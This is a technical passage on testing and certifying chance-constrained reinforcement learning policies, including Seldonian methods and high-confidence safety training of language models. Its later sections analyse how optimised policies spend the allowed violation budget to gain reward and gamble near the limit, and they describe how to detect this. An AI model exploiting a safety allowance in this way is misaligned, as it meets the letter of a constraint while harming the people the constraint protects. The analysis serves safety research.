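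In 50 trials with a real robot arm, it averaged 0.24 collisions per trial and succeeded 62% of the time. The earlier correction method averaged 0.88 collisions and succeeded 56% of the time, and an unconstrained policy averaged 3.6 and succeeded 86% of the time. An average of 0.24 over 50 trials is 12 collisions, which could have happened in as few as one trial or as many as 12. The violation rate in those trials was therefore between 2% and 24%, so the result doesn't show whether the robot met α = 0.2.

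Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 in the reaching task reduced the cost rate only from 0.0032 to 0.0028, while the return fell from −138 to −196. In this method, α works more like a tuning parameter than an allowed violation rate.

### Choosing a substitute

Training on a strict substitute reduces reward, but a designer can recover some of it by training with a looser target and measuring the violation rate. In a separate frozen-lake experiment, Canary's violation rates settled at between a quarter and a half of the α in its constraint. A designer who needs a violation rate of at most 2% on that task could train with α = 0.04 and test whether the policy complies. This works like a back-off in reverse, and the designer has to find the right target again for each task.

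| Constraint in training | Implies the chance constraint? | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| **CVaR** | Yes, if the true CVaR is within the limit | Larger violations do more harm, and each batch contains many runs from the tail |
| **CVaR of a normal distribution** | No, unless the costs are close to normal | Data are scarce, and tests show no heavy tail |
| **Cantelli** | Yes, if the true mean and variance meet the condition | α is small, most runs have some cost, and the costs vary little |
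| **Windows of steps** | Yes with the theorem's threshold, but the tested algorithm does not enforce it | The agent must stay in a safe set, and whole-run results are too noisy |
| **Back-offs** | No, the evidence comes from simulated runs | The limits apply to measurable quantities, and the simulator is accurate |
| **Quantile of simulated runs** | Only if the sample quantile is accurate | The designer can simulate hundreds of runs per episode |
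| **Stepwise safeguard** | Only if the safety estimates describe the corrected policy | Violations during training are harmful, and there is time to adjust each action |

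## Accepting or rejecting a trained policy

Training usually produces several policies, for example from different random seeds, algorithm settings and saved checkpoints, and an engineer will want to deploy whichever looks best. The tests described earlier assume that the engineer chose the policy before collecting the test runs. If the engineer also uses those runs to choose the policy, the true confidence is lower than the stated confidence.

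Suppose 20 candidates all have violation rates just above α = 0.05, and each is tested on its own 59 runs. Each has a 4.8% chance of completing its runs without a violation, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9515²⁰, or about 63%. If an engineer deploys a candidate because it passed, the confidence is therefore 37%, not the 95% the engineer will claim.

Picking the policy with the lowest observed violation rate causes the same problem. If 20 policies each have a true violation rate of 8% and complete 100 runs each, the one with the fewest violations will more likely than not have three or fewer. In another 100 runs, the same policy should have about eight.

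### Correcting for the number of candidates

The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 candidates and a total error of 5%, each test may have at most a 0.25% chance of passing a bad policy, so each candidate needs 117 clean runs instead of 59. By Boole's inequality, the chance of accepting any bad candidate is at most 5%, even if the tests share data.

The length of each test grows slowly with the number of candidates. A thousand candidates would need 194 clean runs each, and a million would need 328. The total number of runs is large because each candidate needs its own test, so 20 candidates at 117 runs each take 2,340 runs.

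The family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one false acceptance. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the term in the context of choosing settings for AI systems, and *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a general method for controlling this rate. For each candidate, the tester starts from the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α and computes a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. A multiple-testing procedure then determines which hypotheses to reject. With the stated confidence, every candidate whose hypothesis is rejected has risk at most α, so the engineer can pick the one with the highest reward without a further correction.

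*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also covers less conservative procedures that control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad candidates among those accepted. These procedures are reasonable for drawing up a shortlist but riskier for choosing one policy to deploy. Breaking the limit often increases reward, so if one candidate on a list of 20 is bad, it may well be the one with the highest reward.

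A tester who can rank the candidates in advance may not need to divide the 5% error allowance among them. The tester starts with the candidate that looks safest, tests each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can be accepted only if the first bad one in the ranking passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the ranking is poor, a failure near the top can end the testing before the tester reaches the good candidates.

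Each gradient update uses data to choose among a continuum of parameter settings, so there is no list of candidates to count and no obvious number to divide the error by. Testing on fresh data avoids this problem.

### Choosing on one sample and testing on another

The standard procedure separates the two uses of data:

1. Use the first sample freely, to train policies, compare seeds and adjust settings.
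2. Choose one policy and freeze it.
3. Fix the number of test runs and the pass mark.
4. Run the policy on fresh trajectories that played no part in the choice.
5. Accept the policy if it passes. Otherwise, report that no policy was acceptable.

If the engineer chooses a policy and then tests it on fresh runs, those runs are independent of the choice, so the ordinary binomial test applies however many candidates there were. For the hospital's limit on close passes, testing all 20 candidates and dividing the allowed error among them would take 7,598 clean rounds for each, or about 152,000 in total. Testing only the chosen policy takes 4,603 fresh rounds, plus any used to choose it.

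A selection procedure needs the option to reject every candidate policy, because all of them may be bad. If it has to return one, it will return a bad policy in that case. But a procedure that always rejects never makes a false acceptance, so a high confidence level doesn't show that a procedure is useful. Developers should also report how often the procedure accepts a policy.

Once a rejected policy has been retrained, the old test data are no longer fresh, because the failed test influenced the new policy. Even with new data, the error probabilities of repeated attempts add up. One solution is to allow an error probability of 2.5% on the first attempt and halve it on each later attempt, so the total never exceeds 5%. At α = 0.05, the first three attempts then need 72, 86 and 99 clean runs.

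One of Lu and Yi's algorithms trains a randomised policy by gradient steps, then tests it on fresh trajectories. Their test problem has eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action, and an allowed violation rate of 13%. Training produced 250,000 successive policies from 168 million trajectories, and they drew one at random. Its violation rate on 602,267 fresh trajectories was 12.62%. Adding a margin of 0.175 percentage points gave 12.79%, which is below the 13% limit, so they accepted the policy.

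A Hoeffding-type formula gave the number of test runs. The policy's true violation rate was 12.60%, which could be calculated because the problem was custom-built. An exact binomial test with about 76,000 runs would have given a policy with that rate a 95% chance of passing at 95% confidence. A policy with a 5% violation rate would have needed far fewer runs, so training to a slightly stricter target can greatly reduce testing.

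### What acceptance means

The confidence is not the probability that an accepted policy complies. Haroon and Fleming (2026) make the same point about their own guarantee in *Certified Safety Curation*. Suppose 90% of the policies that reach the 59-run test have violation rates just above 5%, and the other 10% have rates of 2%. The bad ones pass about 5% of the time and the good ones 30% of the time. Of every 1,000 policies tested, about 45 bad ones and 30 good ones pass, so 60% of the accepted policies are bad even though the test has 95% confidence. A developer can lower that share by sending better policies to the test, or by using a longer test that good policies pass more often.

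Haroon and Fleming certify a set of training data rather than the policy trained on it. They score recorded trajectories for safety with a neural network and keep those above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they draw 200 trajectories at random and learn only whether each exceeded its cost budget. They then test increasingly permissive thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. If a threshold passes, they can claim with 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are over budget. Finally, they train a new policy to imitate the selected trajectories.

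The method certified a selection on four of 15 benchmark tasks. On the others it returned a cautious selection marked as uncertified. The imitating policies on the four certified tasks had average costs between 1 and 9, well within budgets of 20 and 25, but the certificate covers only the selection and doesn't extend to these policies. An imitator can make small mistakes that lead to states absent from its training data, so its violation rate may be higher than the share of bad trajectories it learned from. An operator would therefore still have to test the policy.

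### Seldonian algorithms

The split between choosing and testing is a central feature of Seldonian algorithms, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, set out the framework, and a shorter version followed in the journal *Science*, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour g, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and a confidence δ. The algorithm must satisfy

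P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ δ.

The probability in this formula is a confidence level because only the data are random. Whether the guarantee is also about a proportion of trajectories depends on what g measures.

The algorithms in the *Science* paper divide the data in two. They use the first part to look for a solution that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test on the second part. The test computes a bound on g with a standard statistical tool, such as Student's t-test or Hoeffding's inequality. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Thomas and colleagues call algorithms quasi-Seldonian if they rely on convenient but false assumptions, such as treating an average from a finite sample as exactly normal.

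In their reinforcement learning algorithm, g compares a new policy with the current one:

g = average harm under the new policy − average harm under the current policy.

If the harm of a run is 1 when something undesirable happens and 0 otherwise, both averages are violation rates. The algorithm then guarantees, with the stated confidence, that the new policy's violation rate is no higher than the current one's. This is useful when the current policy's rate is acceptable, but if that rate is 8%, the new policy's may be 8% too. To enforce a fixed limit α, the designer can use α in place of the current policy's violation rate.

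Thomas and colleagues tested the Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal, and each run is one day. The data came from the existing policy, and the algorithms estimated how other policies would perform without trying them. A standard algorithm often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy. It could improve on the existing treatment after one to five months of data.

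Two hundred trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. With little data, the algorithm avoids failures easily because it usually keeps the existing policy, so the improvements after a few months are more informative than the absence of failures. The experiment measured harm with a graded score for low blood sugar that heavily penalized dangerous levels. It therefore tested a limit on average harm, although the framework also allows a limit on the share of bad days.

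### High-confidence training of language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian procedure to language models. Each run is a single answer to a prompt. One neural network, trained on human comparisons of answers, scores helpfulness. Another scores harmfulness, and its score is the cost C.

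During training, the method requires the model's average cost, plus a multiple of the standard deviation, to stay below a threshold τ. The added margin compensates for the tendency of a trained model to look safer on its training data than on new data. The trained model then responds to held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds τ, the method returns no model, and the developer can go back to the base model.

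The guarantee therefore covers the average cost and doesn't limit the share of harmful answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes the method as replacing the constraint on expected cost with a probabilistic guarantee. The probability is the confidence of the test, and the tested quantity is still an expectation, although a reader could easily take the description to mean a limit on the share.

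For example, suppose 80% of a model's answers have a cost of −5 and the other 20% have a cost of 15, where a cost above zero means the answer is harmful. The average cost is −1. With 4,000 test answers, the 95% upper bound on the average would be about −0.8, so the model would pass at τ = 0 even though a fifth of its answers are harmful.

Another weakness is that the training objective does not fix zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. The harmfulness network learns only from differences between the costs of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every cost would therefore fit the human comparisons equally well, but it could turn a passing model into a failing one. An earlier method included training terms that pushed the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

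The main check of the guarantee repeated the procedure 30 times with a small model at 90% confidence. Every model passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out data set. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to support a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, but the trials resampled the same data, which weakens the evidence. No candidate was unsafe, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

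A second experiment trained a larger model once at each of five thresholds, with 4,000 samples reserved for the safety test. The earlier method, which has no safety test, produced unsafe models at the two strictest thresholds, while the new method met all five. It is unclear how much the test contributed, since the new method also trains with a stricter constraint.

The tester could also use the same held-out answers to limit the share of harmful ones, by recording 1 for each answer above the cost boundary and 0 for the rest, then applying the binomial bound. In Chittepu and colleagues' comparisons, the cost network classified 97% to 99% of their models' answers as safe. If 80 of 4,000 fresh answers were above the boundary, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that at most 2.4% of answers are. This claim would depend on the cost network being right and on users sending the same kinds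 of prompts as in the test.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* instead changes the training constraint to push the new model's cost distribution below that of a reference model. If training succeeds, the new model exceeds the cost limit d no more often than the reference model does, whatever d the designer chooses.

### One data set for every policy

A fresh test certifies one policy, but the Bellman certificates of Lu and Yi can check any number of policies with the same data, including one chosen after seeing the data. They are named after the Bellman equation, which computes long-run quantities by working backwards one step at a time.

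As described earlier, they sample n next states for every state–action pair and assume the worst transition probabilities consistent with the sample. A distribution p counts as consistent if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies to p, a standard measure of mismatch, is at most

κ = [(d₀ − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(M/(1 − δ))] / n.

Here d₀ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to, and M is the number of state–action pairs. With confidence δ, the true probabilities are consistent for every pair at once.

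If the consistent sets contain the true values, the backward calculation with the rounded remaining budget gives a valid upper bound for every policy. The confidence stays the same however many policies the engineer checks, because the only random event is whether the sets contain those values.

The formula therefore divides the error among state–action pairs, not among policies. The power-storage problem below has 176 states and five actions, so M is 880. It has 5¹⁷⁶, or about 10¹²³, deterministic policies that depend only on the state. That is too many to test separately, but their number doesn't appear in κ.

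The worst case can be severe when n is small. In the storage problem, a next state that never appeared in the sample may still have a probability of 3% with n = 1,000, compared with 0.7% with n = 5,000. The calculation has to allow for a jump to the worst such state at every step.

Rounding adds a further margin of safety. The storage calculation covers 48 steps and sets aside a small allowance for later steps. In the worst case, rounding and the allowance together use up 0.077 of a 0.30 cost limit. Rounding doesn't affect steps with zero cost, so the actual loss is usually smaller.

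### How many samples the certificate needs

Lu and Yi prove that their algorithm needs, apart from constants and logarithms, a total of

M × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

sampled transitions. The first term is the cost of finding a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the target. The second is the cost of proving that it is safe. The target is the best policy in the class whose violation rate, with rounded costs, is at least ρ below α. Halving this margin quadruples the safety term. Raising γ from 0.85 to 0.99 makes the safety term 15 times larger and the reward term over 3,000 times larger.

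They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with the same kind of simulator access can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Finding the best policy under a chance constraint can take an impractical amount of computation, but learning enough about the environment does not take correspondingly more data.

The formula is more useful for showing how the sample requirement grows than for estimating its size. With the storage settings and ρ = 0.0035, the safety condition in the proof would require about ten billion samples per state–action pair, whereas in the experiment the algorithm began returning policies with 1,500 per pair.

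The theorem also relies on two assumptions that exclude many robots. The first is that each action has only a few possible next states and the designer knows an upper limit on their number. The storage problem has at most four, but a robot subject to continuous noise has infinitely many. The second is that the designer has a planning oracle, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the certificate. Exact planning is NP-hard, so an engineer may have to check a short list of policies instead, and the reward guarantee then covers only the policies on that list.

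### The power-storage experiment

Lu and Yi tested the algorithm on a simulated electricity network with 14 connection points and one battery. The state consists of the battery's charge, the time of day and demand. The policy charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle. Overloaded power lines incur a cost, and the discounted total cost may exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs.

The search covered 145 policies. All but one use thresholds on charge and demand to set when they act, and the remaining one never uses the battery. None of them tracks past overloads, so the experiment doesn't test policies that depend on the remaining budget. The comparison method limits the average cost to αd = 0.045, which guarantees that the chance constraint is satisfied, by Markov's inequality. It may also choose at random between policies before each run.

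For each sample size, Lu and Yi repeated the experiment 60 times with new data:

| Samples per state–action pair | Trials that returned a policy | Trials that found the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 0 | 0 |
| **1,500** | 59 | 0 |
| **3,750** | 60 | 8 |
| **4,000** | 60 | 52 |
| **5,000** | 60 | 60 |

With 5,000 samples per pair, or 4.4 million in all, every trial found the best policy under the chance constraint. Its return is 4.46376. The best possible return under the average-cost constraint is 4.45525, which is lower by 0.00851, or about 0.2%. An operator might not notice the difference, and it would be a weak reason to adopt a more complicated method.

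The saving in data is more substantial. The average-cost method returned no policy with 10,000 samples per pair, but returned one in every trial with 20,000. Its limit of 0.045 is so strict that showing a policy meets it requires a precise estimate of the average cost.

The difference in reward was larger in the synthetic problem with eight decision states, where Lu and Yi searched all 256 deterministic policies that depend only on the state. With eight million samples per pair, the chance-constrained method had an average return of 4.40, about 13% more than the average-cost method's 3.91. A violating trajectory's cost can reach twice the limit in this problem, and even costs below the limit count towards the average, so the average-cost condition excludes many policies that are safe enough. The benefit depends heavily on the problem, and two simulated examples are too few to show what is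 typical.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes a region of safe states with a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside. The classical form proves that an agent starting inside the region never leaves. Prashant and Easwaran use a weaker version, which they call probably approximately safe, for agents whose dynamics are unknown.

The two barriers are the boundaries described earlier. A neural network compresses each image of the environment into a short list of numbers, and each barrier is a linear function of those numbers. The stricter barrier starts around the initial states and grows outwards through the states of safe trajectories, while the looser one starts large and shrinks. The barriers and the numbers of violations in the sample are used to derive a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate.

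Because the same trajectories determine both the barriers and the bounds, the method needs another way to account for selection. It uses a result from scenario optimisation that charges for the number of adjustable parameters. If k of N trajectories violate the relevant constraint and the barrier has v parameters, let m = k + v − 1. The formula for the bound is

( m + √(2m ln(1/(1 − δ))) ) / N.

Each extra parameter therefore counts as much as one more violation. With 100 violations in 1,000 trajectories and 99.9% confidence, the formula gives 13.7% for one parameter and 14.9% for 11.

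This adjustment may be too small. Prashant and Easwaran derive the formula from a theorem that contains an additional factor, which grows rapidly with k and v. In the example with 11 parameters, applying the theorem directly gives about 21% instead of 14.9%. The published bounds are too optimistic unless the way they discard violating trajectories makes the factor unnecessary.

They tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. After initial training, they computed the bounds from 1,000 trajectories, trained the agent further on states between the two barriers, and computed the bounds again. The table also shows two alternatives for the second phase of training. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

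| Training | Ant: violation rate | Ant: reward | CartPole: violation rate | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial phase only** | 11–41% | 0.62 | 21–48% | 0.80 |
| **States between the barriers** | 9–18% | 0.94 | 10–15% | 0.96 |
| **More ordinary training** | 20–45% | 0.81 | 21–43% | 0.91 |
| **Adversarial curriculum** | 9–24% | 0.96 | 10–19% | 0.95 |

Training between the barriers gave the lowest upper bounds on both tasks, with rewards close to the best. But the resulting policies' lower bounds of 9% and 10%, taken at face value, are well above α = 0.05, so a designer with that requirement should reject both.

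Counting the runs that break the limit is a more precise way to decide whether to accept or reject a policy. If 100 of 1,000 fresh runs break it, the exact binomial upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 13% at 99.9% confidence. This bound requires no barrier and does not loosen as the number of parameters grows. Barriers are more useful for showing where the agent may be unsafe, so the engineer knows where to train it further.

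### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test all 20 candidates** | The test runs match deployment | Every accepted policy has a violation rate of at most α | 117 clean runs each for α = 0.05 and 95% confidence |
| **Choose one, then test it** | The test runs match deployment and are fresh | The accepted policy has a violation rate of at most α | 59 clean runs for the same claim |
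| **Seldonian reinforcement learning** | Recorded runs of the old policy are informative about the new one | The new policy does no more average harm than the old one | One to five months of daily records in the diabetes simulation |
| **High-confidence language-model training** | The cost network is right, prompts do not change, and the sample average is nearly normal | The average cost is within the threshold | 4,000 reserved for the test in the larger experiment |
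| **Bellman certificate** | Finite states, few next states, and a simulator that can start anywhere; a planner for the reward guarantee | Any policy that passes has a violation rate of at most α | 1.3 to 4.4 million transitions in the storage problem |
| **Barrier certificate** | Initial states are safe, and the runs match deployment | Upper and lower bounds on the violation rate | 1,000 runs in the experiments |

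If an engineer already has a promising policy, testing it on fresh runs usually takes the least data. Suppose a storage policy has a true violation rate of 12% and the limit is 15%. About 1,400 fresh runs would give the policy a 95% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. At 48 steps per run, that is about 67,000 transitions, a twentieth of what the Bellman certificate needed to return its first policies.

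The Bellman certificate makes more sense when a planner must search a very large set of policies and the problem is small enough to represent in a table. An engineer can also use the certificate to choose a policy in the simulator and then a fresh test to check it on the real system.

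## What can go wrong when the constraint is satisfied

A chance constraint does not limit how much harm a run does once it exceeds d, and the violations can all affect the same people or happen on the same day.

### The size of a violation

With a cost limit of 25, a run with a cost of 26 and a run with a cost of 26,000 each count as one violation. If two policies both exceed the limit in 4% of runs, the first with a cost of 26 each time and the second with a cost of 26,000, both satisfy a constraint that allows violations in at most 5% of runs (α = 0.05). If the second policy earns slightly more reward, an algorithm that maximises reward under the constraint will choose it.

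Lowering the allowed violation rate α does not reliably reduce the size of violations. *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2017) planned the operation of an electricity grid with allowed rates from 1% to 15%, then simulated 2,000 random cases to measure how far the grid exceeded its limits. The largest expected violation generally grew with the allowed rate, but a lower rate sometimes came with a larger one. The paper recommends controlling the size directly, for example with a chance constraint that gives larger violations more weight.

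An operator should store the cost of every run, because a log that records only "pass" or "fail" doesn't show how large the violations were. Even then, the worst runs may be missing. If one violation in 100 has a cost of 26,000 and the others have a cost of 26, a policy with a 4% violation rate produces one high-cost run in every 2,500 on average. A test of 500 runs will probably contain none.

One remedy is to add a second, higher limit that fewer runs are allowed to exceed. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (2017) tested this on a control problem where the aim was to end close to a target. Compared with a single constraint at the 0.5% level, a single constraint at the 20% level gave a smaller typical deviation but a heavier tail. Imposing both constraints also reduced the typical deviation, with only a small increase in the 99.5% bound. In the example above,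 the designer could allow 5% of runs to have a cost above 25 but only 0.1% to have a cost above 200. At 95% confidence, verifying the second limit takes 2,995 runs without a violation, compared with 59 for the first.

Another remedy is to cap the average excess over the limit, counting compliant runs as zero:

E[max(C − d, 0)] ≤ ε.

The policy with a cost of 26 in 4% of runs has an average excess of 0.04, and the one with a cost of 26,000 has an average excess of 1,039. Only the first meets a cap of 0.1. CVaR also reflects the size of violations. Both measures depend on rare, high-cost runs, so no number of test runs can give a confident upper bound on either without a known maximum cost or some assumption about the tail.

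Jung and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on its purpose. An insurance company needs CVaR to set its premiums, while a developer of self-driving cars needs to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident. That limit is enough only if accidents are about equally serious. If the developer counts scratches and deaths as the same event, the constraint again ignores severity, and each needs a separate limit.

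### After the limit is passed

Once a run's cost exceeds d, the run counts as a violation no matter how much more cost it adds. Suppose an agent has exceeded d with a cost of 26 after 300 of 1,000 steps, and each remaining step offers a little extra reward for a cost of 1. Stopping at 26 and continuing to 726 affect the violation rate equally, so the best policy under the constraint collects the reward.

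Sauté RL applies a fixed penalty at every step after the budget runs out. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent does further harm, so it does not discourage further harm. The agent can reduce the total penalty only by ending the run early, and a crash may end it.

The limit can also encourage an agent to gamble when it is close to exceeding it. Suppose a robot has 2 units of budget left and has to get home. The ordinary route has a cost of 3, so it always exceeds the limit by 1. A shortcut has a cost of 2 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.7, so it exceeds the limit 70% of the time, by 18. Taking the shortcut lowers the probability of a violation from 1 to 0.7 but raises the average cost from 3 to 14.6.

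Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, found similar behaviour in a model of an investor who maximises the expected utility of wealth at a future date but must keep the probability of ending below a set floor to at most α. ("Value at risk" is the finance term for a quantile of loss.) When the investor is close to the boundary between ending above the floor and ending below it, the best strategy holds more shares than it would without the constraint, because a rise in the market could still lift wealth above the floor. Once wealth is almost certain to end below the floor, the investor behaves as if the constraint did not exist.

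This strategy produces a recognisable pattern of outcomes. Good outcomes end above the floor, many others fall exactly on it, none fall just below it, and the worst fraction α are much lower. In a robot's log, the same pattern appears as a cluster of runs with costs at or just under d, then a gap, then a group of runs with much higher costs. An operator can also compare the cost per step before and after each run crosses the limit.

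The usual remedy is a fallback controller that takes over when the budget runs out and tries only to minimise further harm. To prevent the gamble in the example, it has to take over earlier, when no safe route fits the remaining budget. This interrupts some runs that would have finished within the limit. The fallback also needs its own tests, and few ordinary runs reach it. If 4% of runs do, collecting 59 of them takes about 1,475 runs, unless a simulator can start from the handover.

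### Violations that earn reward

People usually choose α as a tolerance for accidents, but an optimiser will use it for any violation that increases reward. Suppose a robot serves 20 delivery routes equally often, and each has a shortcut that always breaks the limit. The time saved is worth a reward of 1 on the first route, 2 on the second, and so on up to 20. With α = 0.05, the best policy takes the shortcut on every trip along the twentieth route and on no other route. Its violation rate is exactly 5%, and all of the violations come from choosing that shortcut rather than from accidents.

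Basak and Shapiro's investor uses the allowance in the same way. The best strategy insures against moderately bad outcomes but leaves the worst outcomes, with total probability α, uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure. Which outcomes are left uninsured depends only on α and the market, not on the investor's wealth or attitude to risk. Paying for the insurance leaves less money for the worst outcomes, so losses there are larger than they would be without the constraint.

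Basak and Shapiro compare the probability limit with a cap on expected loss, which weights each loss to reflect the market price of insuring against it. In the worst outcomes, losses under the probability limit were often two to ten times as large as under the cap, but only 1% to 10% larger than with no constraint. The difference between the two constraints therefore comes mostly from the protection the cap adds, rather than from damage the probability limit does.

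The effect also depends on the model of the market. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that when prices can jump suddenly, the investor moves towards insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. Both analyses assume an investor who knows the odds and optimises exactly. A trained neural network meets neither assumption, so it may use only part of its allowance or use it badly, but training still rewards it for violations that increase its return.

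Two patterns in logged data can reveal that a policy is using its allowed violations to gain reward. The violation rate stays close to the allowed probability α and changes with it when the designer retrains with a different value. Violating runs also earn more reward than compliant runs from similar starting conditions. Accidents can produce the first pattern if avoiding them reduces reward, but they are less likely to produce the second.

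A designer can remove the incentive by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every violation, including those within the allowance. In the delivery example, a penalty above 20 outweighs the gain from any shortcut. The same penalty also makes the agent more careful about real accidents, so it may travel slowly or refuse difficult trips. A rule against actions that are certain to break the limit is more selective, but it needs reliable predictions of the violations each action will lead to, and an agent can get around it by choosing actions that are 99% certain to break the limit.

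### Uneven risk

A policy with an overall violation rate of 1% can have a rate of 10% from a tenth of starting conditions and zero from the rest. A hospital robot might be safe in every ward except one with narrow corridors, where it passes too close to someone on one round in ten.

Under the usual definition, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still be dangerous from some starting states. In Wachi and colleagues' formulation, each run starts from a randomly drawn state and the constraint applies to the overall probability of staying safe, so safe starts can offset dangerous ones. Shen and colleagues' theory requires the constraint to hold from every safe state, but their practical algorithm averages over starting states because the standard software they build on does. Readers therefore need to check which version a reported result refers to.

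A constraint for each group g closes the gap:

P(C > d | the run starts in group g) ≤ α, for every g.

Showing with 95% confidence that the overall violation rate is below α = 0.01 takes 299 runs with no violations. Showing the same for each of ten groups takes 299 runs per group, or 2,990 in total, if the tester can choose where runs start. If the tester cannot choose, and one group accounts for only 1% of naturally occurring starts, collecting 299 runs from that group takes about 29,900 runs overall.

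Good policies also fail the test more often. A policy with a violation rate of 0.1% in every group, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation in one group, but a 5% chance of doing so in all ten. A fairer test has to allow some violations in each group, which requires even more runs.

Requiring safety in each ward separately may reduce the policy's reward, because it can no longer offset high risk in a difficult ward with low risk in easy ones. The groups are also hard to choose, since a test by ward will miss a risk that affects wheelchair users equally in all wards. Requiring safety from every starting state would avoid this choice, but a robot with a camera may never start from the same state twice. The tester then needs a model that combines evidence from similar states, and errors in that model can make a dangerous state look safe.

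A tester can spot signs of uneven risk in the logs long before there is enough data to certify each group. If ten equally common groups had equal risk, the chance that the first three violations would all come from the same group is only 1%. However, a tester who tries many ways of grouping the runs will find some coincidences like this, and should then check the suspicious group with new runs.

### Plans reviewed midway

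A plan that meets a chance constraint at the start can appear to break it halfway through. In the earlier two-stage example, with a limit of 10 and α = 0.1, the best policy always goes fast after a first-stage cost of 2. After a first-stage cost of 9, it goes fast 20% of the time and exceeds the limit whenever it does, so the probability of exceeding the limit from that point is 0.2, twice the allowed α.

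| Time of review | Probability of violation | Result at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the run** | 10% | acceptable |
| **After a cost of 2** | 0% | acceptable |
| **After a cost of 9** | 20% | unacceptable |

If a supervisor applies the same 10% limit midway, the robot will go fast only 10% of the time after incurring a cost of 9. The overall violation rate falls to 5%, and the expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0.55.

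Granting a new risk allowance partway through a run can also allow a plan that would have been rejected at the start. Suppose a plan takes its whole 5% risk in the first half of the run and none in the second. If the run is still within its limit after the first half, a supervisor might grant it a new 5% allowance, which makes a riskier second half acceptable. If the second half uses all of that allowance, the violation rate for the whole run is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%.

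Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, call a series of decision problems consistent if the plan that is best at the start remains best each time the planner solves the problem again. They show that a probability constraint generally destroys this property if decisions depend only on the usual state. The constraint covers all the situations a run might reach, but by the middle of the run only one of them has occurred, so the low-risk situations that made the plan acceptable no longer count.

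Chow and Pavone (2015) argue in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* that measuring risk only from the start leads to irrational behaviour. In one example, a controller must limit the variance of its total cost. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second stage always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Under a stricter limit on variance, the controller adds an unnecessary 10 to the second-stage cost whenever the first stage costs 0, so that the total is always 20.

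In their other example, a CVaR constraint fails at the start although it holds in every situation that can follow. With numbers like those used earlier, a run might reach situation A or B with equal probability. In A, 1% of runs cost 80 and the rest cost 10, so the worst 5% average 24. In B, every run costs 24. Both situations satisfy a CVaR limit of 25. Across all runs from the start, the worst 5% are the 0.5% that cost 80 and another 4.5% that cost 24. These average 29.6, so the plan violates the limit.

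This second paradox cannot occur with the violation rate. The rate at the start is the average of the rates in all the situations that can follow, including those where the run has already broken the limit. If none of those rates exceeds α, the starting rate cannot exceed it either.

The reply to these arguments is that the planner should not reapply the original α midway. Carpentier and colleagues themselves call keeping the level unchanged a naive modelling choice. Chow and Pavone carry the remaining risk allowance forward as part of the state. At each step, the planner chooses an action and sets an allowance for each situation that might follow, so that together these respect the current allowance. In the two-stage example, the initial 10% becomes 0% after a cost of 2 and 20% after a cost of 9. A planner that reviews the original plan midway using these allowances will keep it.

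The extra variable makes planning harder. Carpentier and colleagues instead restore consistency by letting decisions depend on the whole probability distribution of the state, an approach they acknowledge is intractable. *Time Consistency* (2022) treats a more manageable case, where random disturbances are independent from stage to stage and take finitely many values.

*Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (2016) points out that consistency conflicts with several desirable properties of risk measures. A designer who gives up consistency to keep one of those properties is not obviously irrational.

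For a fixed policy that runs without interruption, the inconsistency may have no practical effect. In *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, Rudloff, Street and Valladão interpret a consistent policy as one whose planned decisions will actually happen. A fixed policy meets that description if nobody intervenes. When software replans during a run or a supervisor can override the policy, actual actions diverge from planned ones, and the violation rate from the original test no longer applies. The tester then has to include the replanning or the supervisor in the test, which is slow if the supervisor is a person.

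### Conditions that differ from the test

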